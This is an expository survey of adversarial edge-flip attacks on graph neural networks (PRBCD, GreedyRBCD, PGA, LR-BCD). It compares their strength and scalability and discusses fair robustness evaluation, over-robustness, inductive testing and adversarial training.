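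| Model | 5%, GreedyRBCD | 5%, PRBCD | 10%, GreedyRBCD | 10%, PRBCD | 25%, GreedyRBCD | 25%, PRBCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 69.9% | 70.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 47.5% | 47.8% |
| GDC | 74.9% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 64.5% | 62.3% | 53.2% |
| Soft Median with GDC | 77.3% | 73.5% | 74.9% | 69.0% | 69.2% | 61.5% |

PRBCD is clearly stronger on both models. At a 10% budget, it lowers the Soft Median model's accuracy by 13.4 points, while GreedyRBCD lowers it by 7.5. Testing this defence only with GreedyRBCD would therefore miss almost half of the accuracy loss that PRBCD causes.

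Geisler and colleagues conclude that on a plain GCN, the gradient at the clean edges predicts very well how effective a flip will be. An attack that relies on this gradient therefore loses little by never revising its choices. The gradient is less reliable on the other two models, where PRBCD benefits from being able to correct its earlier choices.

Diffusion alone seems to be enough to cause the problem, since the gap for GDC at a 10% budget is 5.8 points without the Soft Median and 5.9 with it. A single new edge changes the paths of many random walks, and so the weights between many pairs of nodes. The slope at p = 0 may therefore be a poor estimate of the effect of raising p to 1.

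Geisler and colleagues also found that GreedyRBCD lowered GDC's accuracy more when it used a GCN's gradient than when it used GDC's own. Accuracy fell to 67.7% when they computed the flips on a GCN and transferred them to GDC, compared with 70.3% when they attacked GDC directly. As expected, PRBCD lowered accuracy more with the direct attack (64.5%) than with the transferred one (67.4%).

The choice of loss probably explains part of the gap for the Soft Median model. When Geisler and colleagues transferred the older greedy attack from a GCN to this model, it lowered accuracy to 76.9% with masked cross-entropy and to 73.3% with the tanh margin. The 73.3% is below the 74.9% that GreedyRBCD reached with masked cross-entropy, even though GreedyRBCD attacked the model directly. A direct greedy attack with the tanh margin might therefore lower accuracy further than the table shows. On GDC, the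 same change of loss changed accuracy under the transferred attack by only 0.7 points.

### Choosing the targets first

GreedyRBCD and PRBCD rely on the attack loss to steer flips towards vulnerable nodes. In *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) select those nodes before the search begins. Their method, the partial graph attack (PGA), computes the loss only over those nodes.

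To find out what makes a node vulnerable, they ran PGD on a GCN and compared the nodes whose predictions changed with those that stayed correct. They considered five properties: degree, classification margin and three measures of a node's position in the graph. Degree and margin were the best predictors in most cases. PGA therefore applies three filters:

- **Probably misclassified already.** The attacker doesn't know the true labels of the test nodes, so PGA drops nodes whose two highest class scores are nearly equal, where the model is most likely to be wrong.
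- **High degree.** A node with many neighbours can usually withstand a few false ones.
- **Large margin.** The model is too confident about these nodes for a few flips to matter.

The first filter also discards some nodes that would have been easy to change. But removing it weakened the attack in all 20 combinations of dataset and model that Zhu and colleagues tried.

PGA then narrows the set of edges it considers. For each target, it finds the class that the model ranks second and collects the nodes that the model assigns to that class, since a link to one of them will probably change the target's prediction. It computes the gradient once for all these possible links and keeps only the nodes that appear in the highest-ranked links. For removals, it considers only nodes within a few steps of a target.

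The rest of PGA is a greedy attack. It computes the gradient for each remaining candidate, flips the K candidates with the highest gradients, and repeats until it has used the budget. Its loss adds the tanh margin to masked cross-entropy.

The next table shows the accuracy of a GCN after each attack with a 5% budget. PGD used the tanh margin here.

| Dataset | PGD | PRBCD | GreedyRBCD | PGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
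| Cora | 72.3% | 70.3% | 68.9% | 66.3% |
| Citeseer | 65.6% | 63.6% | 62.9% | 61.1% |
| Cora ML | 71.7% | 69.2% | 67.2% | 62.6% |
| PubMed | 68.9% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 30.0% |

Zhu and colleagues attacked ten models, five of which had defences. PGA was the strongest attack in 36 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, although some of its leads were within the variation between runs. They report that it was also faster than the other attacks in most cases. On PubMed, PGD took more than 30 minutes and a greedy attack that flips one edge at a time took four hours, because both consider every pair of nodes.

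PGA's lead does seem to come from how it selects targets. When Zhu and colleagues chose the targets at random and kept everything else the same, accuracy was 70.0% on Cora and 67.4% on Cora ML, close to GreedyRBCD's results. When they targeted nodes that the filters classified as robust, accuracy on Cora fell only to 75.5%.

The filters improve on the tanh margin mainly by accounting for degree. The tanh margin weights nodes with the same margin equally, however many neighbours they have, so degree affects the search only through the gradient's estimate of each flip's effect.

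### Was the comparison equal?

The comparison was fair in some respects. Zhu and colleagues gave none of the attackers access to the victim's weights. They computed every attack on a substitute GCN and then ran the victim on the changed graph. They used the original code for PRBCD and GreedyRBCD, and gave PGD a better loss than it originally had. But this set-up measures how well the flips transfer, not how strong each attack is with full access to the model. A white-box attacker would know which nodes the model already misclassifies and would not need PGA's first filter.

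The PGD baseline is probably too weak. PGD and PRBCD maximise the same loss under the same budget, and Geisler and colleagues found them similar on Cora ML and Citeseer. On PubMed, however, Zhu and colleagues report 68.9% for PGD with the tanh margin, 54.6% for PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 41.1% for PRBCD. They kept the original settings for the baselines, and a likely cause is that the step size didn't suit the new loss.

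The PubMed results are also hard to compare with earlier ones. At the same 5% budget, GreedyRBCD left a GCN with 66.1% accuracy in Geisler and colleagues' experiments but only 29.6% in Zhu and colleagues'. The test set probably explains most of the difference. Geisler and colleagues tested on nearly all of PubMed's 19,717 papers, while the percentages in Zhu and colleagues' tables fit a test set of 1,000. If that is the size, the 5% budget of about 2,200 flips allows more than two per test paper. Choosing targets carefully then matters less, which may be why PGA and GreedyRBCD perform about equally well. GreedyRBCD's large lead over PRBCD is harder to explain, because PRBCD was ahead in Geisler and colleagues' experiments at similar numbers of flips per target. Settings that suited those experiments may not have suited PRBCD in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

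Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) identify this as a general problem in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. They found that researchers often test new attacks under more favourable conditions than the baselines, and that the choice of target nodes and how the victim was trained can completely distort the results. Their benchmark tunes every victim and substitute model on validation data and repeats each test on five data splits. It covers attacks on individual nodes and includes PRBCD but not GreedyRBCD or PGA, so its results can't show which of the three is strongest.

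PGA itself could make better use of its budget. On Cora it selected 276 targets. When each was attacked separately, one false neighbour was enough to change the prediction for 229 of them, and two were enough for the other 47. A 5% budget allows 263 flips, which could change about 246 predictions if the flips didn't interfere with one another. But accuracy on the GCN fell by only 15.8 points, or 158 papers if the test set had 1,000. Part of the gap may come from interference between flips and part from differences between the substitute model and the victim.

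### Looking beyond the next flip

PGA chooses its targets more carefully, but it still picks each edge by its estimated immediate effect. *Projective Ranking-based GNN Evasion Attacks* (2022) criticises the greedy method GradArgmax for doing this, because a flip that achieves little now may make later flips more effective. The gradient can also be zero or misleading, which leaves a greedy attack with no sound basis for choosing. The paper's method instead learns to rank all possible changes by their value to the whole attack, and it can reuse the ranking when the budget changes. The paper reports strong results in comparisons with GradArgmax and RL-S2V, an attack based on reinforcement learning. The criticism also applies to GreedyRBCD, because recomputing the gradient after each step updates the ranking but doesn't account for how a flip affects later ones.

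*EvA* (2025) uses an evolutionary search instead of gradients, repeatedly altering a collection of candidate attacks and keeping the most damaging ones. It reports stronger results than recent gradient-based attacks. GreedyRBCD is still used to test defences, though. For example, *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) runs it alongside PRBCD.

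## How large a graph can the attacks handle, and at what cost?

Geisler and colleagues ran PRBCD and GreedyRBCD against a GCN on Products, a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products with edges between items that customers often buy together. On an ordinary 11 GB graphics card, PGD and the older greedy attack can barely handle PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes, mainly because they need more memory.

### How the cost grows

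The table shows how each attack's resource use grows with the number of nodes n, the budget Δ, the block size b and the number of steps E. It leaves out constant factors and the resource use of the attacked model, which for a GCN grows with the number of edges.

| Attack | Memory | Time | Minimum block |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | Δ | Δ | none |
| Greedy gradient attack | n² | Δ · n² | none |
| PGD | n² | E · n² | none |
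| PRBCD | b | E · b log b | Δ |
| GreedyRBCD | b | E · b | Δ/E |

DICE doesn't run the model, so it only has to store its flips.

The greedy attack and PGD have an n² term because they compute a gradient for every pair of nodes. The greedy attack recomputes all of these gradients for each flip, while PGD recomputes them at each step, and its number of steps doesn't depend on the budget. With a 5% budget on arXiv, the greedy attack would compute them 58,312 times, and PGD would compute them 500 times if it ran for as many steps as PRBCD.

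PRBCD and GreedyRBCD replace n² with b. PRBCD's extra factor of log b presumably comes from sorting the block to find the pairs with the lowest flip probabilities. GreedyRBCD only has to find the highest gradients, which doesn't require a full sort.

PRBCD's memory use still depends indirectly on the size of the graph. The block must hold at least Δ pairs, and Δ is usually a fixed share of the edges, so a graph with ten times as many edges eventually needs a block ten times as large. Even so, memory grows much more slowly than n².

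### From formulas to bytes

Geisler and colleagues calculated the memory needed for the adjacency matrix alone. A dense matrix stores every entry, including zeros, at 4 bytes each, while a sparse matrix stores only the edges, at 20 bytes each (two 8-byte node numbers and a 4-byte weight).

| Graph | Nodes | Dense matrix | Sparse matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 2,810 | 31.6 MB | 0.32 MB |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB |
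| arXiv | 169,343 | 115 GB | 23.3 MB |
| Products | 2,449,029 | 24 TB | 2.47 GB |
| Papers100M | 111,059,956 | 49 PB | 32.3 GB |

PGD can't save memory by switching to the sparse format, because it needs a flip probability and a gradient for every pair of nodes, including pairs with no edge. When every pair has an entry, the sparse format takes five times as much memory as the dense one.

The dense figures cover a single copy of the matrix. PGD also stores the flip probabilities, their gradients and the intermediate results used to compute those gradients. An attack on PubMed takes around 20 GB in total, or about 13 times the size of the matrix. arXiv has 74 times as many pairs, so at the same ratio an attack would take about 1.5 TB. Geisler and colleagues extrapolate that PGD would need around 1 TB on arXiv.

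The multigraph version of PGD in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* has a variable for each edge-node pair. On a graph the size of arXiv, it would have 197 billion variables, compared with 14.3 billion for ordinary PGD.

### What PRBCD costs in practice

Geisler and colleagues measured PRBCD's peak memory and time per step in attacks on a GCN. The last column is the time per step multiplied by 500, the number of steps in their main experiments.

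| Graph | Block size | Memory | Time per step | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 1 million | 0.34 GB | 0.12 s | 1 minute |
| PubMed | 2.5 million | 0.89 GB | 0.32 s | 2.7 minutes |
| arXiv | 10 million | 4.29 GB | 1.55 s | 12.9 minutes |

Memory and time closely follow the block size. From Cora ML to arXiv, the number of node pairs grows by a factor of about 3,600, but the block grows by a factor of 10 and both memory and time by about 13. On arXiv, PRBCD needs less than half a percent of the memory that PGD would.

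The running time on arXiv is less certain than it appears in the table. Geisler and colleagues say in the main text of the same paper that training a model for 500 steps and then attacking it for another 500 takes less than 2 minutes. They explain in a footnote that the table's measurements are "slightly more pessimistic" because they include preprocessing and postprocessing, and they promise to make the figures consistent in a later version. But the figures differ more than sixfold, and they don't report how long the extra processing takes. Either figure is short enough for routine testing.

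Ngo and colleagues timed both attacks in 2026 on newer cards with 44 GB of memory. They attacked 50 nodes one at a time, with one flip per node, so their times aren't comparable with those above. The table gives the total for all 50 nodes.

| Graph | PGD | PRBCD |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 111 s | 159 s |
| Citeseer | 135 s | 210 s |
| PubMed | 4,115 s | 174 s |
| arXiv | out of memory | finished |

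PRBCD is slower than PGD on the two small graphs. It spends time drawing and sorting random blocks, and it can save little time on a graph with fewer than six million pairs. PRBCD therefore has no clear speed advantage on small graphs, and PGD has the benefit of considering every pair at each step. From Cora to PubMed, the number of pairs grows by a factor of 53. PGD's time grows by a factor of 37, while PRBCD's grows by only 9%.

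### When the model becomes the limit

On arXiv, a block of 10 million pairs is nearly nine times the graph's 1.17 million edges, so the search uses most of the resources. On Products, the same block is small compared with the graph's 62 million edges, and the GCN itself becomes the main bottleneck.

Training a three-layer GCN on the whole Products graph takes roughly 30 GB of memory, and Geisler and colleagues used a 32 GB card for these experiments. Most of the memory stores intermediate results needed to calculate gradients. If a layer describes each node with 256 numbers, one set of results for 2.4 million nodes takes 2.5 GB, and each layer produces several sets. An attack needs more memory for the gradients of the flip probabilities.

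Geisler and colleagues made the attack fit in memory with checkpointing, which discards some intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculates them to compute the gradient. They also split large operations, such as matrix multiplications, into smaller pieces. This works because a node's result in one layer depends only on the node and its neighbours, so the computer can process a few rows of the adjacency matrix at a time. Checkpointing doesn't change the gradient, but recalculating takes extra time.

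Some models are hard to attack directly even on much smaller graphs. To backpropagate through the random-walk weights of GDC, the diffusion method from the previous section, Geisler and colleagues had to invert an n × n matrix. This takes O(n²) memory and O(n³) time, so they attacked GDC models directly only on small graphs.

*Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar problem with a defence that uses a second network, GPR-GAE, to clean the graph before classification. The defender can clean arXiv in batches, but a gradient-based attacker has to store GPR-GAE's results for every edge at once, including all the pairs in PRBCD's block. The paper therefore tests the defence on arXiv only with transfer attacks, and reports that a direct PGD attack is impractical even on Citeseer. It suggests this difficulty could count as an advantage of the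 defence. But high memory use stops only attackers with limited hardware, and it also prevents the defender from measuring how well the model would withstand a direct attack.

### Attacking one node among 111 million

Geisler and colleagues also used PRBCD for local attacks, on graphs as large as Papers100M, a citation network of 111 million papers. Papers100M has 45 times as many nodes as Products, but a local attack changes only the target node's own edges, so there are n candidates instead of roughly n²/2.

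A GCN would still be a problem at this scale. Its prediction depends on every node within a few steps of the target, and a single neighbour with many edges can bring in a large part of the graph. Geisler and colleagues therefore attacked PPRGo, a GNN designed for very large graphs. PPRGo processes each node's features separately and then takes one weighted average, instead of passing information along edges several times. The weights come from personalised PageRank:

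Π = α(I − (1 − α)D⁻¹A)⁻¹

D is a diagonal matrix of node degrees. The entry Πᵢⱼ is the probability that a random walk from node i ends at node j, if the walk stops with probability α before each step. PPRGo keeps only the k largest weights for each node, so a prediction uses at most k nodes.

Changing the target's edges changes these weights, and inverting the matrix again at every step would be far too slow. But if node i is the target, the attack changes only row i of the matrix in brackets. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse without starting again. With Q = Π/α and v for the change in row i, the target's new weights are

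Πᵢ′ = α( Qᵢ − Qᵢᵢ · vQ / (1 + (vQ)ᵢ) )

where Qᵢ is row i of Q and (vQ)ᵢ is entry i of vQ. (The change v equals −(1 − α) times the change in row i of D⁻¹A. The factor −(1 − α) is missing from the definition printed in the paper.) The formula is differentiable, so PRBCD can follow its gradient to the flip probabilities. Only about b × k numbers enter the calculation, however large the graph is. With a block of 2,500 candidates and k = 64, for instance, that would be 160,000 numbers.

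Attacking one node in Papers100M used 2.8 GB of memory and took about 15 seconds per step, again including preprocessing and postprocessing, though the main text gives less than 10 seconds. Thirty steps were enough, so one target takes around seven minutes. At that rate, attacking all 111 million nodes in turn would take about 1,500 years on a single card, so this result doesn't show that a global attack on such a graph is possible.

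The next table shows how often the attack changed PPRGo's prediction for the target. The budget is a percentage of the target's own edges.

| Budget | Cora ML | Products | Papers100M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.3% | 68.3% | 90.0% |
| 25% | 31.7% | 85.8% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 58.3% | 95.0% | 97.5% |

On Papers100M, 30 blocks of 2,500 contain at most 75,000 candidates, or 0.07% of the possible neighbours, yet most attacks succeeded with a budget of 10%. This supports the argument that many flips are nearly interchangeable. Geisler and colleagues didn't repeat the Papers100M experiments with different random seeds, so these figures are rougher than the others. That may be why the success rate dips at a budget of 50%.

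SGA, another local attack, saves memory by searching only a small subgraph around the target and computing its flips on a simplified GCN. Two comparisons with PRBCD on arXiv gave opposite results. In Geisler and colleagues' experiments on a GCN, with a budget of a quarter of the target's edges, PRBCD succeeded against 92% of targets and SGA against 58%. In Ngo and colleagues' experiments, SGA succeeded against 37% of targets with one flip and PRBCD against 23%. With five flips, the rates were 59% for SGA and 39% for PRBCD.

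The main difference is probably access to the model. Geisler and colleagues computed PRBCD's flips with the victim's gradient, while Ngo and colleagues computed them on a separate GCN. Ngo and colleagues also limited the attacker to one to five flips, whatever the target's degree, and deliberately included the nodes with the most edges, which are harder to attack. PRBCD's lead over SGA may therefore disappear when the attacker doesn't have the victim's weights.

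### How much damage the attacks do on large graphs

The table gives the accuracy of a GCN on the two largest graphs that Geisler and colleagues used for global attacks. They computed the flips on a GCN.

| Graph | No attack | DICE, 5% | PRBCD, 5% | DICE, 10% | PRBCD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 70.6% | 69.0% | 35.1% | 67.1% | 23.5% |
| Products | 75.1% | 71.7% | 49.5% | 68.8% | 46.5% |

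With a 10% budget, PRBCD lowers accuracy by 47.1 points on arXiv and 28.6 on Products. DICE, which mixes the classes at random, lowers it by only 3.5 and 6.3, so random mixing explains little of PRBCD's damage on these graphs, as on Cora ML.

On Products, doubling the budget from 5% to 10% lowers accuracy by only three more points. The remaining nodes may be harder to attack, but the block may also have been too small. The attack keeps at most 5 million pairs each time it redraws the block, which is enough to hold all 3.1 million flips allowed by a 5% budget but not the 6.2 million allowed by a 10% budget.

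Another research group found less damage on arXiv. In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023), PRBCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 71.9% to 48.9% with a 5% budget and to 41.8% with a 10% budget. The drop at 10% is 30.1 points, about two thirds of the drop Geisler and colleagues measured. The trained models were different, and the attack settings may have been too, so the 23.5% figure applies to one GCN and attack rather than to GCNs on arXiv in general.

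### Are larger graphs easier to attack?

Geisler and colleagues report that attacks with a 10% budget remove 22% of a GCN's original accuracy on Cora ML, 67% on arXiv and 38% on Products. They suggest that large graphs may be more fragile, but caution that the datasets also differ in other ways and leave a rigorous study to future work.

One of these differences is the budget, which is a percentage of all edges. Only 29% of the papers on arXiv are targets, so edges between the other papers increase the budget even though there is little reason to attack them.

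*EvA* uses a stricter rule that counts only edges touching at least one target node. If the test papers on arXiv were spread evenly through the graph, about half of all edges would count (1 − 0.71² = 0.50), so a budget of 10% of all edges would equal about 20% of the edges that touch a target. The two rules give almost the same budget when nearly every node is a target.

Products is close to that case, since around 90% of its nodes are test nodes, so its 2.8 flips per target come mainly from the graph's density. Its nodes have about 50 neighbours on average, so a fixed percentage of the edges allows more flips per node, but each new neighbour has less influence on the average over a node's neighbours. Flips per target is therefore not a fair way to compare budgets across graphs either, unless it accounts for degree.

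### Larger and faster attacks since 2024

Recent studies mostly use arXiv as their large graph, although it has only 7% as many nodes as Products. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) calls arXiv "massive" and tests its defence there with PRBCD, because older methods such as Zügner and Günnemann's poisoning attack are infeasible at that size. Ngo and colleagues note that arXiv is small by industry standards. Even so, of their seven attacks, only PRBCD, SGA and a simple baseline that doesn't use gradients finished on it within the 120-hour limit.

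*EvA* includes a way to strengthen PRBCD without using more memory. It splits the target nodes into groups and attacks them one at a time, starting each attack from the graph the previous one produced. Because each group gets its own search, the attack can consider more node pairs in total. Each group also gets a share of the budget based on how many edges touch it. On the arXiv dataset, this made PRBCD stronger with the same block size, while a single attack with a comparably large block ran out of memory. However, the grouped attack takes longer, and flips that one group doesn't need can't go to another.

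*Attack by Unlearning* (2026) reports a method that scales to millions of nodes. The method considers only links between the attacker's nodes and a small set of candidates, instead of the whole graph, so the number of variables depends on the size of that set. However, it works through machine unlearning, which removes the influence of selected data from a trained model. This changes the model's weights, so the method is not an evasion attack and its scale is not directly comparable with PRBCD's.

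## What makes a global attack a fair test?

The usual evaluation on citation graphs can misjudge robustness in two ways. A global budget doesn't limit how many edge flips land on one node, so the attacker can replace a node's entire neighbourhood and lower the model's accuracy even when the model has made no avoidable mistake. The test nodes also usually belong to the graph that the model trained on, so a model can keep its accuracy under attack by memorizing that graph, without being robust.

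### Flips that change the right answer

A person can see that an adversarial image still shows the same object, even though the classifier gets it wrong. Nobody can check a large graph this way, so researchers assume that flipping a few edges leaves every node's true class unchanged.

An edge-flip budget that is small for the whole graph can be large for a single node. On Cora ML, a 5% budget allows 399 flips, while the average node has 5.7 neighbours. Zügner and colleagues therefore also required Nettack to preserve the graph's degree distribution. But an attacker can still rewire the whole graph without changing any node's degree by repeatedly swapping endpoints between pairs of edges.

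Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, tested the assumption on synthetic graphs, where they could calculate the best possible classifier. Each training graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% if they don't, which imitates Cora. Each node has 21 features that vary randomly around its class's average, and a parameter K sets the distance between the two averages. Because these rules are known, the best possible classifier can use Bayes' theorem to find the most likely class of a new node from its features, its edges and the other nodes' labels. The researchers treat this class as the true one and check whether an attack changes it.

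Each edge is strong evidence in such a graph. A neighbour from class 1 multiplies the odds that the new node belongs to class 1 by about 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. Ignoring the features, three neighbours from class 1 therefore give odds of about 74 to 1. If an attacker adds three neighbours from class 2, the odds become even, and a fourth makes class 2 more likely. Typical features multiply the odds by e^(K²/2), which is 1.6 at K = 1 and 90 at K = 3, where they have slightly more effect than three neighbours.

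The next table shows the percentage of new nodes whose most likely class changes when the attacker links them to nodes of the other class. The first two rows give the best classifier's accuracy without and with the edges.

| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy, features only | 59.0% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Best accuracy, features and edges | 90.3% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
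| Class changes after 1 flip | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| After 2 flips | 31.2% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| After 3 flips | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| After as many flips as the node has edges | 60.0% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| After two more than that | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

At K = 1, three flips can change the right answer for almost half of the nodes. A model that keeps its old prediction for those nodes counts as robust in an ordinary evaluation, but it is now wrong. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. To measure it, they count the flips a prediction withstands and calculate what share come after the true class has changed. With as many flips as the node has edges, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness at K = 0.5. That figure comes from a deliberately weak attack, which links the target to the nodes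 of the other class with the most similar features. With Nettack, a much stronger attack, the share was 11.4%.

A model that ignores edges is the extreme case of over-robustness. No edge flip can change its predictions, so its robustness score is perfect. Yet at K = 0.5, even the best such model is right only 59% of the time. A defence can therefore raise adversarial accuracy by making the model ignore useful evidence. One remedy is label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges and combines them with the model's predictions. At K = 0.5, it cut the GCN's over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing test accuracy.

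A few false citations don't change what a paper is about, so if they make a system mislabel the paper, the attack has succeeded from the operator's point of view. But if even the best classifier would make the same mistake, the error doesn't show that the GNN used its evidence badly. Avoiding the error would require extra information or a model that relies less on edges, and that model would do worse on clean graphs.

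The experiment is a limited guide to PRBCD's results because it attacks single nodes, and a global attacker might spread the flips more thinly. Real graphs also have no known best classifier. On Cora ML, the weak attack needed more than ten flips to change a GCN's prediction for the median paper with a single neighbour, which suggests over-robustness but doesn't prove it. However, when the attack was strong, models ranked in the same order whether or not the score accounted for changes of class, though with weak attacks the order could change considerably.

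### LR-BCD: a limit for every node

A global attack can avoid the most extreme rewiring if each node has its own limit on edge changes, called a local budget. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first global attack with such limits. The researchers had found that PRBCD often changed more edges at a node than the node originally had when it attacked a GCN on Cora ML. Their attack, LR-BCD (locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent), keeps PRBCD's random blocks and gradient steps but replaces the projection.

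The usual local budget is half of a node's degree, rounded down. A node with five neighbours can take part in two flips, and a node with one neighbour cannot take part in any. Each flip counts against the local budgets of both its endpoints and against the global budget.

These limits make an exact projection much harder. With one global budget, PGD and PRBCD only have to find a single number μ to subtract from every flip probability. With local budgets there is another unknown for every node, and each flip depends on two of them. LR-BCD therefore uses a greedy approximation:

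1. Clip every value to between 0 and 1 after the gradient step.
2. Sort the flips by their values before clipping, highest first.
3. Take the flips in that order. If the global budget and both endpoints' budgets have enough left, keep the flip's probability and subtract it from all three.
4. Otherwise set the probability to 0 and try the next flip. Stop when the global budget runs out.

(This follows the pseudocode. In the main text of the same paper, a flip that doesn't fit within the remaining budget instead receives whatever is left.) At the end of the attack, the same procedure chooses the edges to flip, with each flip now counting as 1. All the budgets are whole numbers, so the result contains no fractional edges and needs no random draw.

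For example, suppose that papers A, B, C and D have 2, 4, 6 and 8 neighbours. Their local budgets are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the global budget is 3. The attacker is choosing the final edges from four candidates:

| Flip | Value | Global budget left | Local budgets left | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–C | 0.9 | 3 | A: 1, C: 3 | flip |
| A–D | 0.8 | 2 | A: 0, D: 4 | skip |
| B–C | 0.6 | 2 | B: 2, C: 2 | flip |
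| B–D | 0.3 | 1 | B: 1, D: 4 | flip |

The global budget allows the attack to flip A–D, but the first flip used up A's local budget, so LR-BCD flips B–D third instead. Without local budgets, the attack would flip the three pairs with the highest values, and A would go from two neighbours to four, half of them new.

The same rule would forbid the flip between papers 1 and 5 in the five-paper example, because each has only one neighbour. It would also forbid every other flip in that graph, because only paper 4 has a local budget above zero.

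The new projection's time and memory use grow with the block size in the same way as PRBCD's, as long as the block is at least as large as both the global budget and the number of nodes.

### What the local limits cost the attacker

The next table compares the accuracy of an undefended GCN after each attack. The test papers were not in the training graph, and the global budget is a percentage of half the sum of their degrees, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in earlier sections.

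| Graph | No attack | PRBCD, 5% | LR-BCD, 5% | PRBCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 10% | PRBCD, 25% | LR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.9% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 59.1% | 60.8% | 44.1% | 47.9% |
| Cora ML | 82.5% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 38.0% | 48.5% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 59.3% | 62.5% | 51.7% | 54.7% | 38.0% | 45.3% |
| PubMed | 77.4% | 62.2% | 64.3% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 39.3% | 52.8% |

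At a 10% budget, LR-BCD causes 73% to 93% of the accuracy loss that PRBCD causes. At 25%, this falls to 65% to 89% because local limits block more flips. Most of the GCN's measured weakness therefore doesn't depend on changing any node's edges by more than half its degree.

The loss of strength seems to come from the local budgets, not the greedy projection. When Gosch and colleagues removed these budgets on Cora ML, LR-BCD performed about as well as PRBCD. *EvA* later reported a larger gap on the same graph. With a 10% budget, a GCN kept 64.4% accuracy after LR-BCD and 58.5% after PRBCD.

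Half the degree is a convention, and Gosch and colleagues themselves used a quarter on arXiv. They write that there is no clear way to find the best local budget, and leave the choice to experts on each application. No simple rule is safe, because on the synthetic graphs at K = 1, even a single flip changes the true class of 9.1% of nodes. A strict limit, however, can rule out changes that a real attacker could make. For example, a fraudster who can buy ten links for an account with two friends will not stop at one. The limit should reflect the cost of links if the aim is to estimate what such a person could do, or the number of links it takes to change the right answer if the aim is to find avoidable mistakes.

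Some recent evaluations do not tie the limit to degree. Ngo and colleagues allow five flips, which for a node with three neighbours is the same number as in the "two more" row of the table of synthetic graphs.

Local budgets also help with proofs of robustness, which must rule out every permitted set of flips. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) uses these budgets to shorten the search. If a node has five removable edges and a local budget of two, once the search has removed two, it can treat the other three as fixed.

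### Robustness by memory

In transductive learning, the model trains on a graph that already contains the test papers but not their topics. An evasion attack in this setting changes a graph that the defender has already seen.

Gosch and colleagues show that this makes perfect robustness trivial. The defender trains any GNN, stores the clean graph, and runs the GNN on the stored copy whatever graph arrives later. The attacker's flips never reach the model, so its accuracy under attack equals its clean accuracy.

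This trick is the best possible defence by the benchmark's measure. An attacker can always leave the graph unchanged, so no model can have a lower error under attack than on the clean graph. If the defender adds the stored copy to the GNN with the lowest clean error, the GNN's error under attack equals that clean error, so no other model can do better. But the system is useless in practice because it also ignores genuine changes to the graph.

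The remedy is inductive evaluation, which works as follows:

1. Remove the validation and test nodes, with all their edges, from the graph.
2. Train the model on what remains.
3. Add the test nodes and their edges.
4. Attack the enlarged graph and measure accuracy on the test nodes.

The stored copy no longer helps, because it doesn't contain the nodes that the model has to classify, though a defender could still use it to undo flips between two training nodes. Partly for this reason, *EvA*, which also adopts inductive evaluation, starts its search with flips that touch at least one target node.

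The setting can affect attack results even for an ordinary GCN, which has no stored copy, but the size of the difference varies. Erdogan and colleagues ran PRBCD in both settings with a budget of 5% of all edges. On Cora, a GCN's accuracy fell from 78% to 41% in the transductive setting and from 75% to 42% in the inductive one. On Citeseer, it fell to 41% in both. The gap is larger in *EvA*, where PRBCD with a 10% budget on Cora ML left a GCN with 65.5% accuracy in the transductive setting and 58.5% in the inductive one. There is therefore no fixed correction for converting the attack results in earlier sections from one setting to the other.

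The definition of the budget also matters. With a 5% budget on Cora, the accuracy of Erdogan and colleagues' GCN dropped to 42%, while the GCN in the table above kept 66.7%. Both experiments used 10% of the papers for testing, but the first set its budget at 5% of all edges and the second at 5% of half the test papers' total degree. The first budget allows about 263 edge flips and the second about 26, or roughly one for every ten test papers.

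### Adversarial training as a test case

Memory matters most when the defender trains specifically to resist attacks. Adversarial training shows the model attacked graphs during training so that it learns to classify them correctly. Xu and colleagues built such a defence from PGD, with the objective

minimise over W, maximise over p: f(p, W)

where f is the cross-entropy loss. Their min-max attack has the same two players in the opposite order. Here the attacker responds to the current weights, and the training has to find weights that hold up against the response. The loop has two steps:

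1. Hold the weights fixed and take 20 PGD steps on the flip probabilities to raise the loss, projecting onto the budget each time.
2. Hold the flip probabilities fixed and take one training step on the weights to lower the loss on the attacked graph.

They repeated this 1,000 times, compared with 200 steps of ordinary training, and widened the GCN's hidden layer from 16 to 32 units to give it more capacity. With 5% of the edges changed, the misclassification rate fell from 28.0% to 22.0% on Cora and from 36.0% to 32.2% on Citeseer. The error rate on the clean graphs hardly changed.

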